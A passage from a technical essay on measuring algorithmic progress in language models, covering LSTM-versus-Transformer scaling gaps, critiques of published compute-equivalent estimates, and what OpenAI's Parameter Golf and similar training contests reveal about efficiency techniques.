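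A laboratory with a few GPUs could try 256 configurations of each of two designs at both 4 million and 34 million parameters. With Lourie and colleagues' schedule, one configuration at 34 million parameters takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, including the extra runs from each checkpoint. At a third of an A100's peak speed, all 512 configurations of that size would take about 26 days on one GPU. Lourie and colleagues say that a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, so the 512 smaller configurations would add at most about three weeks. Four GPUs could finish both sizes in less than two weeks.

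That budget is enough to rank the designs fairly at the sizes tested and to see how hard each is to tune. It isn't enough to forecast results at a billion parameters, because two sizes can't determine the irreducible loss. Adding a third, larger size helps, and it needs fewer runs. Lourie and colleagues worked out how to divide a budget among four sizes, each needing four times as much compute per run as the last, to predict results at the next size up. In their plan, the largest size gets about 20% fewer runs than the size below it but about three times the compute. They have not yet tried this plan in practice.

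For the laboratory above, 16 runs of each design at 134 million parameters would take half as much compute as one run at a billion parameters, or about as much as the rest of the search. If a design's good settings are as common at that size as the 28.1% that Lourie and colleagues measured, 16 runs would almost certainly include one within 0.1 bits per character of the best. Post-norm would probably need more runs, because its good settings were still scarce at that size.

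## The gap between LSTMs and Transformers, and estimates of algorithmic progress

People who forecast AI progress want to know how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to a given loss. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOPs to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²³ four years from now, which many more organisations could afford. Forecasters multiply these savings by the growth in physical compute to get the growth in effective compute.

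Several published estimates of algorithmic progress are similar, partly by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and argues that they describe three different things. Two concern the compute needed to train a model, and one concerns the cost of running it.

### A scaling law with a date in it

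Much of the debate about training starts from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It combines test perplexities from about 200 papers with new evaluations of 25 more models, and keeps the 231 results with a known publication date, parameter count and amount of training data. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the tests were the Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103.

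To separate better methods from larger runs, they put the publication date $Y$ into the Chinchilla formula. A later model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)} \qquad L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

$Y_0$ is a reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are the yearly rates of progress in using parameters and data. The researchers compared about 90 versions of this model. Their preferred version has separate constants $A$ and $B$ for each benchmark. It omits the irreducible loss because their data gave only a poor estimate of it.

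Training compute is about $6ND$, so savings in parameters and data multiply. If the parameters and the data needed for a given loss each halved every 16.8 months, compute would halve every 8.4 months, which is the halving time Ho and colleagues found (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* extends its trend from 2014 to 2023 to get its best-known figure, a 22,000-fold gain. The paper calls this extrapolation naive and notes that its dataset contains no gain of even 10,000-fold. The result also depends heavily on the halving time. Over nine years, the ends of the paper's interval, 14.3 and 4.5 months, compound to gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. The abstract of the NeurIPS version gives a still wider range for the halving time, 2 to 22 months at 90% confidence.

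Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer lowers the loss by 4.6% compared with other designs, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM. They use the same method to convert this into a 7.2-fold compute-equivalent gain, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The conversion depends heavily on the compute exponent. With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling study, which also fitted no irreducible loss, a 4.6% reduction would be worth only about 2.6 times the compute.

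### Laboratories choose their own budgets

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula assumes all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods. But some have better methods than others, and a laboratory can learn how good its methods are from small experiments before it decides how much data and compute to use. The fit doesn't include this difference in quality, so it attributes the effect to the measured quantities.

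If laboratories with better methods also train on more data, the fit overstates how much data helps, so the fitted exponent $\beta$ is too high and the estimated yearly rate of progress is too low. If they instead train on less data because they expect to win with a modest run, both errors reverse.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% a year when method quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on assumptions about how much laboratories differ.

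There is some evidence for the second case. Ho and colleagues' data exponent is about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in controlled experiments with fixed methods. Yearly progress is the date coefficient divided by this exponent, so Whitfill first estimated that the 2024 study overstates the yearly growth rate about ninefold. Dividing the growth rate behind the 22,000-fold figure by nine leaves 13% a year, or about threefold over nine years.

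That is probably too low. The 0.37 comes from a fit that includes an irreducible loss. The 0.04 comes from a fit that leaves it out, and that alone makes the exponent smaller. Whitfill acknowledges that the studies could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of their models. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by a co-author of the 2024 paper, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

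### Removing improvements one at a time

As a remedy, Whitfill suggests running experiments in which the researcher assigns the compute or the method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with small models. They started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats. They chose that level because every version could reach it.

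| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Post-norm to pre-norm | 1.87 |
| Plain gradient descent to AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| Ordinary to gated feed-forward block | 1.17 |
| Layer normalization to the simpler RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Older to newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Each older version got only a light search over learning rates, so some of these gains may be overestimated. Lourie and colleagues' comparison showed that post-norm in particular needs a long search.

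The gains from individual components also don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four of the older components at once. Based on the separate measurements, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original Model T. Removing one part from a design built around it can reduce efficiency more than removing several parts that belong together.

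Switching directly from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a gain of 7.9×, while multiplying the gains from the separate steps gives 21.7×. From the literature, the researchers estimate gains of at most 2× for mixtures of experts, about 3× for better datasets and about 1.6× for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by 7.9× gives a total of about 76×, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000×.

### Two slopes

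The remaining possibility is that the Transformer's advantage is small in small models and grows with compute. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text. They used the GPT-2 tokenizer, windows of 128 tokens and 40 training tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate at four or more sizes in each family and used the trend to set it at the other sizes. They measured the FLOPs of one batch with a profiler and scaled the count up to the whole run, so the comparison doesn't rely on the $6ND$ rule.

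The LSTM has a single layer because one layer worked noticeably better than two at both ends of the size range. The researchers also switched off dropout, a regularization method that earlier LSTMs relied on when training text was scarce. With plentiful text, dropout made the results worse. In one small LSTM, removing it lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

They subtracted an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9 nats from every result and fitted a power law to each frontier from 10¹⁶ FLOPs upwards. The reducible loss fell as $C^{-0.093}$ for the Transformer and $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM. The Transformer's exponent is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found with the same tokenizer.

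The growth of the gap follows from these two exponents. Suppose both models reach the same loss, the LSTM with compute $C_L$ and the Transformer with $C_T$. Then

$$k_L\,C_L^{-0.067} = k_T\,C_T^{-0.093} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C_T \propto C_L^{0.067/0.093} = C_L^{0.72}$$

where $k_L$ and $k_T$ are the fitted coefficients. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is

$$\frac{C_L}{C_T} \propto C_L^{0.28}$$

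so it grows by $10^{0.28}$, or about 1.9 times, for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Counted in the Transformer's compute, which rises more slowly, the gain grows as $C_T^{0.39}$, or about 2.4 times per tenfold increase.

The gaps that Gundlach and colleagues report between LSTMs and Transformers fit this calculation. The gap is 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 nats and 29-fold at 4.4. Subtracting the irreducible loss of 1.9 leaves reducible losses of 3.4 and 2.5. By the fitted exponents, an LSTM needs about 98 times more compute to get from 3.4 to 2.5, and a Transformer about 27 times more. The gap should therefore grow 3.6-fold, from 7.9 to about 28.

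This agreement confirms only the arithmetic, because the reported gaps also come from the fitted curves. The gap at 5.3 nats is 5.9 when read from individual training curves. The modern and retro Transformers, by contrast, have almost parallel curves, so the improvements between them have about the same effect at every size tested.

### From 10¹⁷ FLOPs to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their estimate of the compute used in a typical large training run in 2023. They published a first version in November 2025 and a revised one in November 2026.

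| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Gap at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| LSTM to Transformer at the 2023 budget | 725 | 352 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation of compute | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Improvements assumed to help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | 3,360 |

The parts multiply to the totals, apart from rounding. The second part is the gain from dividing compute between model size and text as the 2022 study recommends. The researchers derived it mathematically from the two laws. The Transformer in the row above it still uses the 2020 division, so its gain is well below the total.

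The revision raised the measured gaps slightly but halved the extrapolated total, which shows how sensitive such a long extrapolation is to small changes in the fitted curve. The largest run in each family used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The Transformer's curve therefore has to hold for another five orders of magnitude, and the LSTM's for more than eight, because an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match the 2023 Transformer, or 3,360 times the Transformer's training compute.

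The extrapolation only works if compute means the Transformer's compute. The gap is 7.9 when the Transformer has used 10¹⁵ FLOPs. If it grows 2.4 times with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, it reaches about 4,500 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, reasonably near the published total. If 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs is the LSTM's budget instead, the gap grows 1.9 times with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute and reaches only about 430.

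The estimated gap also depends on the choice of compute budget. The figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs comes from a trend line through a large set of notable models. Ho and colleagues put the compute budgets of frontier models at about 10²⁵ FLOPs, where the same slopes would give a gap about thirteen times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their total is to the slopes. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. If they anchor the curve differently, the range becomes 17 to 2.16 million.

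The anchor is the point where the curve stays fixed while its slope changes. The narrower range matches a calculation that anchors the LSTM's curve at about 10¹⁶ FLOPs, where the fitted data begin. The wider range matches one that keeps the fitted coefficient fixed, which anchors the curve at one FLOP, sixteen orders of magnitude below the data. The first calculation is more sensible because its curve still passes near the measured points, but the top of the narrower range is still 74 times the bottom. That range also leaves out uncertainty about the irreducible loss, which the researchers set to the same value for both designs.

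The total of 3,360 is therefore weak support for the estimate of 22,000. The researchers' estimates for datasets and tokenizers would account for most of the 6.5-fold difference, but both numbers are so uncertain that they could agree by chance. The experiments do support the claim that the gap grows with compute over the measured range.

A stronger test would be to train an LSTM with about 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is what the fitted curves predict it would need to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁸. This would extend the LSTM's curve by three orders of magnitude. It would take only about two weeks on one A100 at a third of its peak speed, though an LSTM would probably run slower than that because it must process the tokens of each window in order.

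### What the largest LSTM is made of

The LSTMs also have an unusually large share of their weights in the embedding table. Every model uses a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and shares one table between the input and the output. The largest LSTM has a width of 384, so its table has 50,257 × 384, or 19.3 million, weights, which is 94% of its 20.5 million parameters. The recurrent part has only about 1.2 million.

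| | Width | Shared table | All parameters | Table's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LSTM and Transformer | 32 | 1.6M | 1.6M | nearly all |
| Largest LSTM | 384 | 19.3M | 20.5M | 94% |
| Largest Transformer | 256 | 12.9M | 29M | 44% |

About 94% of the largest LSTM's arithmetic is therefore used to score the vocabulary. Over the measured range, the Transformers go from being nearly all vocabulary table to being mostly layers, while the LSTMs' proportions hardly change, so the two exponents describe different stages of growth.

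This could bias the extrapolated gap in either direction. While the table holds most of the weights, widening an LSTM raises its compute roughly in proportion to width. Above a width of about 6,300, the recurrent weights outnumber the table, and compute grows with the square of the width. If loss depends mainly on width, large LSTMs would improve more slowly per FLOP than the small ones did, and the true gap would be larger than the extrapolated one.

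On the other hand, a small LSTM uses most of its compute on a large table and very little on recurrence. The table's share shrinks as the model grows, so large LSTMs might improve faster than the fitted curve predicts, which would make the gap smaller. Gundlach and colleagues used a single vocabulary throughout, so their runs can't show which effect is stronger, or whether either is large. At the largest size, adding a second layer increased compute by only a few percent and made the model worse, which is weak evidence against the idea that the LSTMs had too few recurrent weights. Repeating the sweep with a vocabulary of a few thousand tokens would be a better test.

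The 128-token window probably favours the LSTM. Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers in 2020 on windows of 1,024 tokens, plotting loss against parameter count excluding embeddings. The LSTMs did as well as the Transformers on tokens near the start of the window but did worse on later ones. A 128-token window contains only early positions, so a longer one would probably have widened the gap.

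The result is also specific to this LSTM, a plain design that would have been available in 2012. In the xLSTM and Olmo comparisons, newer networks without attention matched or beat Transformers at equal compute, so not every recurrent network has this steep penalty.

### Progress compared with what?

If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if a Transformer with mixture-of-experts layers is trained on a larger budget each year and nothing else changes, its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer, whose curve they assume is parallel to its own, stays at 2, so the measured growth is zero.

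This effect can look like a stream of new ideas in estimates based on published models. In Ho and colleagues' dataset, later models tend to have both better methods and more compute, and the researchers warn that the two are hard to separate. In their main model, progress depends on the date and the scaling exponents are fixed. Versions that allow different exponents, including ones that change over time, predicted held-out results almost as well. We therefore can't tell from their data whether progress came from steady invention or from a few inventions whose value grows with scale.

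Under the second explanation, a laboratory with a small budget has seen much less progress than one at the frontier. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates the difference from the first version's figures. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain over an LSTM was 21,400-fold along the rising compute frontier but only 155-fold at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which gives doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. The doubling time is less sensitive to errors than the total gain, since halving the 21,400 would lengthen the 7-month figure by only about two weeks.

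Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Without it, the doubling time at fixed compute would be far longer than 13 months.

Forethought also questions the fixed factor of 2 for mixtures of experts. One later scaling study estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOPs, and another estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOPs. Both found that the gain keeps growing with compute, so at equal compute their estimates would differ by much more than a factor of 3. If either is right, more of past progress depended on larger training runs.

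### How much came from data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 study by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, varies the training text, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 and its web pages linked from Reddit to OLMo 2 and a heavily filtered web corpus. They trained combinations of these with five amounts of compute from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, choosing the best model size for each. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

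At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, replacing the 2019 text with the newest text had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, a gain of 1.51 times a year. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the newest one had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute, or 1.24 times a year. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, about half the threefold yearly rate that Epoch AI now gives for the 2024 study.

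Patel and Han describe the gains from the recipe and the data as mostly independent, because adding one effect for each explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap a great deal. Multiplying the 12.0-fold gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from the recipe gives 44, but the overall gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 over six years, little more than the gain from data alone. As in the ablations, multiplying separately measured gains overstates the total.

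The study starts with GPT-2, so it doesn't cover the switch from LSTMs. Because it uses small models, its results may also overstate the value of filtered text. Patel and Han suggest that larger models have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text, and that heavy filtering leaves too little text for long training runs. They add that much model research has aimed to make larger runs possible, which a compute multiplier measured at 10¹⁹ FLOPs doesn't capture.

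### What this changes in forecasts

These numbers affect forecasts of whether AI systems that automate AI research would set off a software intelligence explosion. This is a feedback loop in which better systems find better training methods, which lead to still better systems, without any growth in computing hardware. In the usual model, the loop speeds up if doubling the total research effort more than doubles training efficiency.

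Epoch AI's essay explains that most estimates of this return assume that research effort, sometimes together with compute for experiments, produced all past progress. If part of that progress came from training larger models with the same few inventions, these estimates overstate the return, and an explosion looks less likely. The essay also gives a reason to adjust the return upward. Existing estimates assume threefold progress a year, while the essay's best guess for total progress, including post-training, is about tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. On balance, its author considers an explosion less likely than before, but doesn't rule it out.

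Forethought finds that scale dependence could raise or lower the forecast. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which suggests slower future progress. But if each new level of compute makes different inventions worthwhile, past rates are a poor guide to what automated researchers would find at levels nobody has yet reached. Both essays treat progress at fixed compute as the quantity that matters here, but there is little evidence on it, and the direct measurements stop at about 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

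The same question affects policy. Some proposals would cap the size of training runs and also restrict research on training methods, because those methods keep improving. Forethought argues that if most gains appear only at larger scale, a cap alone would stay effective for longer than these proposals assume. Trying to slow research while letting training runs grow would work less well, because at a large enough scale researchers would notice a much better design even if it were badly implemented. By 2026, for instance, a poorly implemented Transformer might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times.

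## Parameter Golf, a contest under a limit on bytes and training time

Gundlach and colleagues measured training methods by swapping them one at a time in models they controlled. Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran in spring 2026, produced much less systematic evidence about many similar methods. OpenAI published a small working language model, set limits on its size and training time, and invited anyone to lower its loss. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, most of whom used AI coding agents.

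Entrants trained models on FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, and OpenAI scored the models in bits per byte (BPB) on a held-out part of it. The contest ran from 18 March to 30 April according to OpenAI's official terms, although OpenAI later described it as lasting eight weeks. During the contest, the best verified score fell 13.6%, from 1.2244 to 1.058 BPB. OpenAI also accepted an entry that scored 1.057 but arrived a day late.

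### Why bytes and minutes

Each submission, including its weights and training code, had to fit in 16 MB, and training had to finish within ten minutes on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. An organiser can check both limits by reading the file size and timing the run. Limits on parameters and FLOPs would have needed rules for vocabulary tables, weights that the model uses several times per token, and the attention correction, and entrants would have exploited whatever those rules left out.

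The limits on bytes and training time also reward different things from the parameter and FLOP caps they replaced. Under a parameter cap, a 32-bit weight and a one-bit weight count the same, so everyone would use 32 bits. Under a byte cap, the precision of each weight becomes a design choice. A time cap rewards code that keeps the chips busy, which a FLOP cap does not.

By a rough estimate, the starting model used about a seventh of the compute available within the time limit. *Metriplector* (Oprisa and Toth, 2026), a paper on a physics-inspired architecture, puts the model's training at 7.2 billion tokens. Paudel and Sheshappanavar, whose analysis of the contest supplies most of the figures below, say that cutting each weight from eight bits to six freed about 4 MB. That is a quarter of a byte per weight, which implies about 16 million weights. The $6ND$ rule then gives about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs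 for the run. Eight H100s at their peak 16-bit speed, about 990 trillion operations per second each, could do nearly 5 × 10¹⁸ in ten minutes.

It also trained on about 450 tokens per weight, roughly thirty times the best ratio in Porian and colleagues' tuned runs. In the Chinchilla formula, that makes the data penalty small and the size penalty large. The contest was therefore limited by model capacity rather than text, and many of the successful techniques can be understood as ways to get more capacity out of 16 MB, often by doing more arithmetic.

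The ten-minute limit covers only the final run, and no limit in the contest covers the search that led to the winning scores. Sponsors offered $1 million in computing credits, which Runpod distributed to participants, according to its *OpenAI Parameter Golf*. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay discussed below, quotes a 2024 price of about $3.44 per H100-hour. At that price a full-length run costs about $4.60, and the credits would have paid for over 200,000 of them, or more than a hundred per submission.

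### More weights in the same file

16 MB holds 16 million weights at eight bits each, 21 million at six bits, or 128 million at one bit. Rounding a network to six bits after training damages it, so entrants rounded the weights in every forward pass of training to let the network adapt to the error. Rounding is a step function, so it has no useful gradient, a problem it shares with spiking units. The usual fix is to pass the gradient through the rounding step unchanged in the backward pass.

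Entrants used the freed space to widen the feed-forward block from two to three times the model width and to add two layers, for a total of 11. With standard attention matrices, this larger model has about 50% more weights than the original, but six-bit storage only makes room for a third more. Lossless compression of the weight file must have made room for the rest. Switching the compression program to Brotli, a one-line change, was popular for this reason.

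Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe six bits as the sweet spot, since entries with eight-bit, ternary and binary weights all scored worse on average. This is plausible, but most of the eight-bit entries were early ones, so the averages don't isolate the effect of precision. The best precision also differs between parts of a model. Small errors in the output layer directly distort the predicted probabilities, and early entrants improved their scores by storing the vocabulary table, which the input and output layers share, in 16 bits while compressing everything else.

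Two 16 MB models can have very different parameter counts, and two models with equal parameter counts can differ eightfold in file size, depending on how they store their weights. Parameter count doesn't reflect this difference in storage.

#### Repeated layers

Another way to get more out of 16 MB is to run some layers twice. OpenAI credits one entrant with the first accepted entry to make this work. The entry repeated layers 4 and 5, started repeating them only partway through training, and gave the second pass partly separate feed-forward weights. In an 11-layer model, running two layers a second time adds about 18% to the layers' FLOPs and, if the passes share all their weights, nothing to the file size.

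ALBERT, which takes the same idea to its limit by storing a single layer and repeating it, looked good per parameter but poor per FLOP in Tay and colleagues' study. Repeating layers was more attractive in Parameter Golf, where bytes were scarce and much of the available compute was going unused. Each repeat still took time that could have gone to training on more text.

#### A larger vocabulary

Many later entries replaced the starting model's 1,024-token vocabulary with one of 8,192 longer tokens. Each forward pass then covers about 50% more text, and a 1,024-token window reaches back about 3,800 bytes instead of 2,500, but the vocabulary table is eight times as large. At an illustrative width of 512 and six bits per weight, the table grows from 0.4 MB to 3.1 MB, which is a fifth of the whole file.

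With the larger vocabulary, a score of 1.058 BPB is about 2.71 nats per token. The starting model has a lower loss per token, 2.04 nats, but a worse BPB, so only BPB ranks the two correctly.

Some entrants also changed how the tokenizer handles capital letters, so that "The" and "the" share an entry. BPB remains a fair comparison only if the tokenizer can restore the original text exactly. The CaseOps tokenizer does this by emitting separate tokens for capitalization, which the model must also predict.

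### The same weights, scored another way

One of the largest gains came without changing the model. The original scoring code cut the test text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the first token of a block had no context and the average token had about 512 tokens before it.

Write $\ell(t)$ for the model's average loss on a token that has $t$ tokens before it. With blocks of length $T$, the reported loss is

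$$L_{\text{blocks}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell(t)$$

A sliding window moves forward by only $s$ tokens at a time and scores only the last $s$ tokens in each position, apart from the very start of the text:

$$L_{\text{sliding}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{t=T-s}^{T-1}\ell(t)$$

The second average is lower because $\ell(t)$ falls as context grows, but it needs $T/s$ times as many forward passes. With $T$ = 1,024 and $s$ = 64, every scored token has at least 960 tokens of context and the evaluation takes 16 times as many passes. Paudel and Sheshappanavar put the gain at 0.032 BPB, almost a third of the record's fall in the first five days.

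At the starting model's 2.4 bytes per token, 0.032 BPB is 0.053 nats per token. That is about as large as the hybrid's lead over the Transformer at 10²¹ FLOPs in Merrill and colleagues' study. This problem doesn't affect their comparison if one procedure scored both models. But when losses come from different papers, a difference of this size can come entirely from the scoring code, and few loss tables state the stride.

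The choice can also favour one architecture. A recurrent network can carry its running summary from one block into the next without extra computation, so block boundaries need not worsen its score. A Transformer starts each block with no context unless the blocks overlap, which takes more computation. If Bhatti's character models were scored only on the last position, their evaluation was the extreme case of a sliding window, with $s$ = 1.

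#### Learning during the test

Other entrants let the model keep learning while OpenAI tested it. In the version OpenAI describes, the program scores a chunk of a document, then trains a small set of add-on weights on that chunk, and discards the updates when the document ends.

Adapting to the test text is legitimate if each part is scored before the model adapts to it. BPB measures the size of a compressed file, and a program decompressing that file would have the same earlier text and could make the same updates. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe the variant behind the final records as adapting to the whole evaluation text "before scoring", which would be a leak if taken literally. OpenAI reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard and judged such strategies valid after careful review, so the paper's description is probably imprecise.

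The training FLOPs don't include these updates, and the parameter count doesn't reflect them. The test loss is also now the loss of a learning procedure, whereas the losses in earlier sections are for models with fixed weights.

#### Blending in word counts

In the last week, leading entrants mixed the network's predictions with those of an n-gram model, the kind of counting that beat Bhatti's word model, applied here to bytes:

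$$P_{\text{mix}} = \lambda P_{\text{neural}} + (1-\lambda)P_{\text{n-gram}}$$

The formula is valid only if each set of probabilities sums to one over all possible next bytes, and it is easy to break this condition without noticing. If a faulty table made the mixture sum to 1.1, the program would report a score 0.14 BPB ($\log_2 1.1$) better than the true one, an error equal to most of the improvement made over the whole contest.

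### What 1,430 scores can tell

Paudel and Sheshappanavar collected all 2,037 pull requests, the proposed code changes through which people entered. They kept one row per entry, which left 1,810, of which 1,478 had a usable score. They discarded 48 with scores below 0.9 BPB as suspected leaks of the test data, which left 1,430. OpenAI had verified only 61 of the 1,478 scores, and nearly all the others were the entrants' own reports.

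They then searched the titles, descriptions and settings files for keywords for 84 techniques. For each technique, they subtracted the average BPB of the entries that used it from the average of those that didn't, so a positive difference means the entries that used it scored better on average.

This difference includes the general improvement in entries over time as well as any gain from the technique. In an invented example, suppose 700 early entries average 1.18 BPB and 730 late ones average 1.08. If 230 of the late entries adopt a useless technique introduced in April, its users average 1.08 and everyone else averages 1.138, so the technique appears to lower the loss by 0.058 BPB. The same effect is visible in the real table, where the top entry, the n-gram method with fallback to shorter contexts, has a difference of 0.180, more than the 0.166 by which the verified record fell in the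 entire contest.

To reduce the bias, Paudel and Sheshappanavar repeated the calculation on the 429 entries that scored below 1.10.

| Technique | Entries using it | Difference, all 1,430 | Difference, 429 below 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram with fallback | 28 | 0.180 | 0.080 |
| GPTQ, a method for rounding weights after training | 664 | 0.155 | slightly negative |
| Brotli compression | 310 | 0.149 | slightly negative |
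| PPM, an adaptive n-gram method | 57 | 0.111 | 0.025 to 0.032 |
| Repeated layers | 405 | 0.079 | slightly negative |
| Gated DeltaNet in place of attention | 50 | 0.076 | 0.025 to 0.032 |

Almost every difference shrank to about zero. The n-gram method was the clear exception, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.10. Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that it improved even strong entries.

The other techniques may still be useful despite their near-zero results, because selecting entries by score distorts the comparison. An entry without GPTQ could only get below 1.10 if something else about it was unusually good, so the comparison is between GPTQ and that other strength. In addition, about half of the 429 entries used GPTQ, six-bit weights and weight averaging, which leaves few ordinary entries to act as a control group.

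A more serious problem with the n-gram result is that it rests on scores nobody reproduced. All 429 entries scored below 1.10, so the average of those without the method must be below 1.10 too. A difference of 0.080 then puts the average n-gram entry below 1.02, well under the best score OpenAI verified, 1.057. The verified record fell by only about 0.006 BPB in the last week, when leading entrants were adopting the method.

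Some of those scores may be valid, but there are good reasons to doubt them. OpenAI reports that when entries that broke the rules scored unusually well, other people's coding agents sometimes copied the invalid idea and built on it. The 0.9 cut-off removes the worst cases but leaves everything between 0.9 and 1.057 in the data.

The keyword labels add some noise. For example, Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe SmearGate, a popular technique, as a gate that suppresses high-variance signals, while OpenAI, which reviewed the entry that introduced it, describes it as blending each token's embedding with the previous token's. Paudel and Sheshappanavar call their measure observational and note that only re-running entries with one technique switched off would establish that technique's effect. Such a study would need little compute, since each run takes ten minutes.

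### Contests that fix something else

Parameter Golf belongs to a small group of contests that each hold one quantity fixed and let people compete on another.

| Contest | Fixed | Entrants improve | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | 16 MB, ten minutes on eight H100s | BPB | 1.058, or 1.057 with the late entry (closed) |
| NanoGPT speedrun | loss of 3.28 nats per token, eight H100s | training time | 6.7 seconds (October 2026) |
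| NanoGPT Slowrun | 100 million training tokens | loss | equal to a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens (March 2026) |
| BabyLM | 10 or 100 million words of training text | scores on language tests | no single record |

In the speedrun's main track, contestants train a model about the size of GPT-2 small to the target loss as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Of that 31-fold speedup, METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas imported from existing papers and libraries, 3.0 to adapted ideas, and 1.6 to ideas invented in the speedrun. METR cautions that the list omits failed attempts, and that what helps at 124 million parameters may not help at 100 billion.

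*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a co-author of Gundlach's study, estimated the FLOPs used in each record run and found that they fell almost in proportion to training time. Improvements that left the FLOPs unchanged, such as faster code, sped up training by only about 1.1 times over the whole period. The estimate predates the autumn of 2026, when the record dropped from 67.6 seconds to 39.9 and then to 6.7.

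*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the last step. Brunborg used the machine's processors, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. For each recent sequence of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often came next. The network receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Most of the gain comes from stock phrases, but the effect is clearest on rare quotations. On passages that appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, a model trained without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 nats, while the hinted model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19 nats.

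The network trains on only a small part of that text. A $6ND$ estimate would leave out the rest of the 37 billion tokens and the work of building the table, and the table adds nothing to the count of trained weights. In Parameter Golf, the table would exceed the byte limit many times over, so entrants could only blend in small tables. The speedrun has no byte limit, and its largest gain since the start of 2025 came from the same basic idea.

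Unlike Parameter Golf, Slowrun limits the amount of training text, and entrants try to reach the lowest loss with it. SourcePulse's *slowrun*, a summary of the project, lists tracks of 15 minutes, one hour and unlimited time, and a starting loss of 3.402 nats. According to *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an announcement from its organiser Q Labs, a group of 1.8-billion-parameter models with 18 billion weights in all matched a result that a standard model would need ten times as much text to reach. The group had 180 weights per training token, while the Parameter Golf baseline had 450 tokens per weight. The two contests are at opposite ends of the trade-off in the Chinchilla formula, and a method that works well in one may be useless in the other. For example, heavy regularization is standard in Slowrun but less useful for a model with 450 tokens per weight, which has little chance to memorize its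 text.

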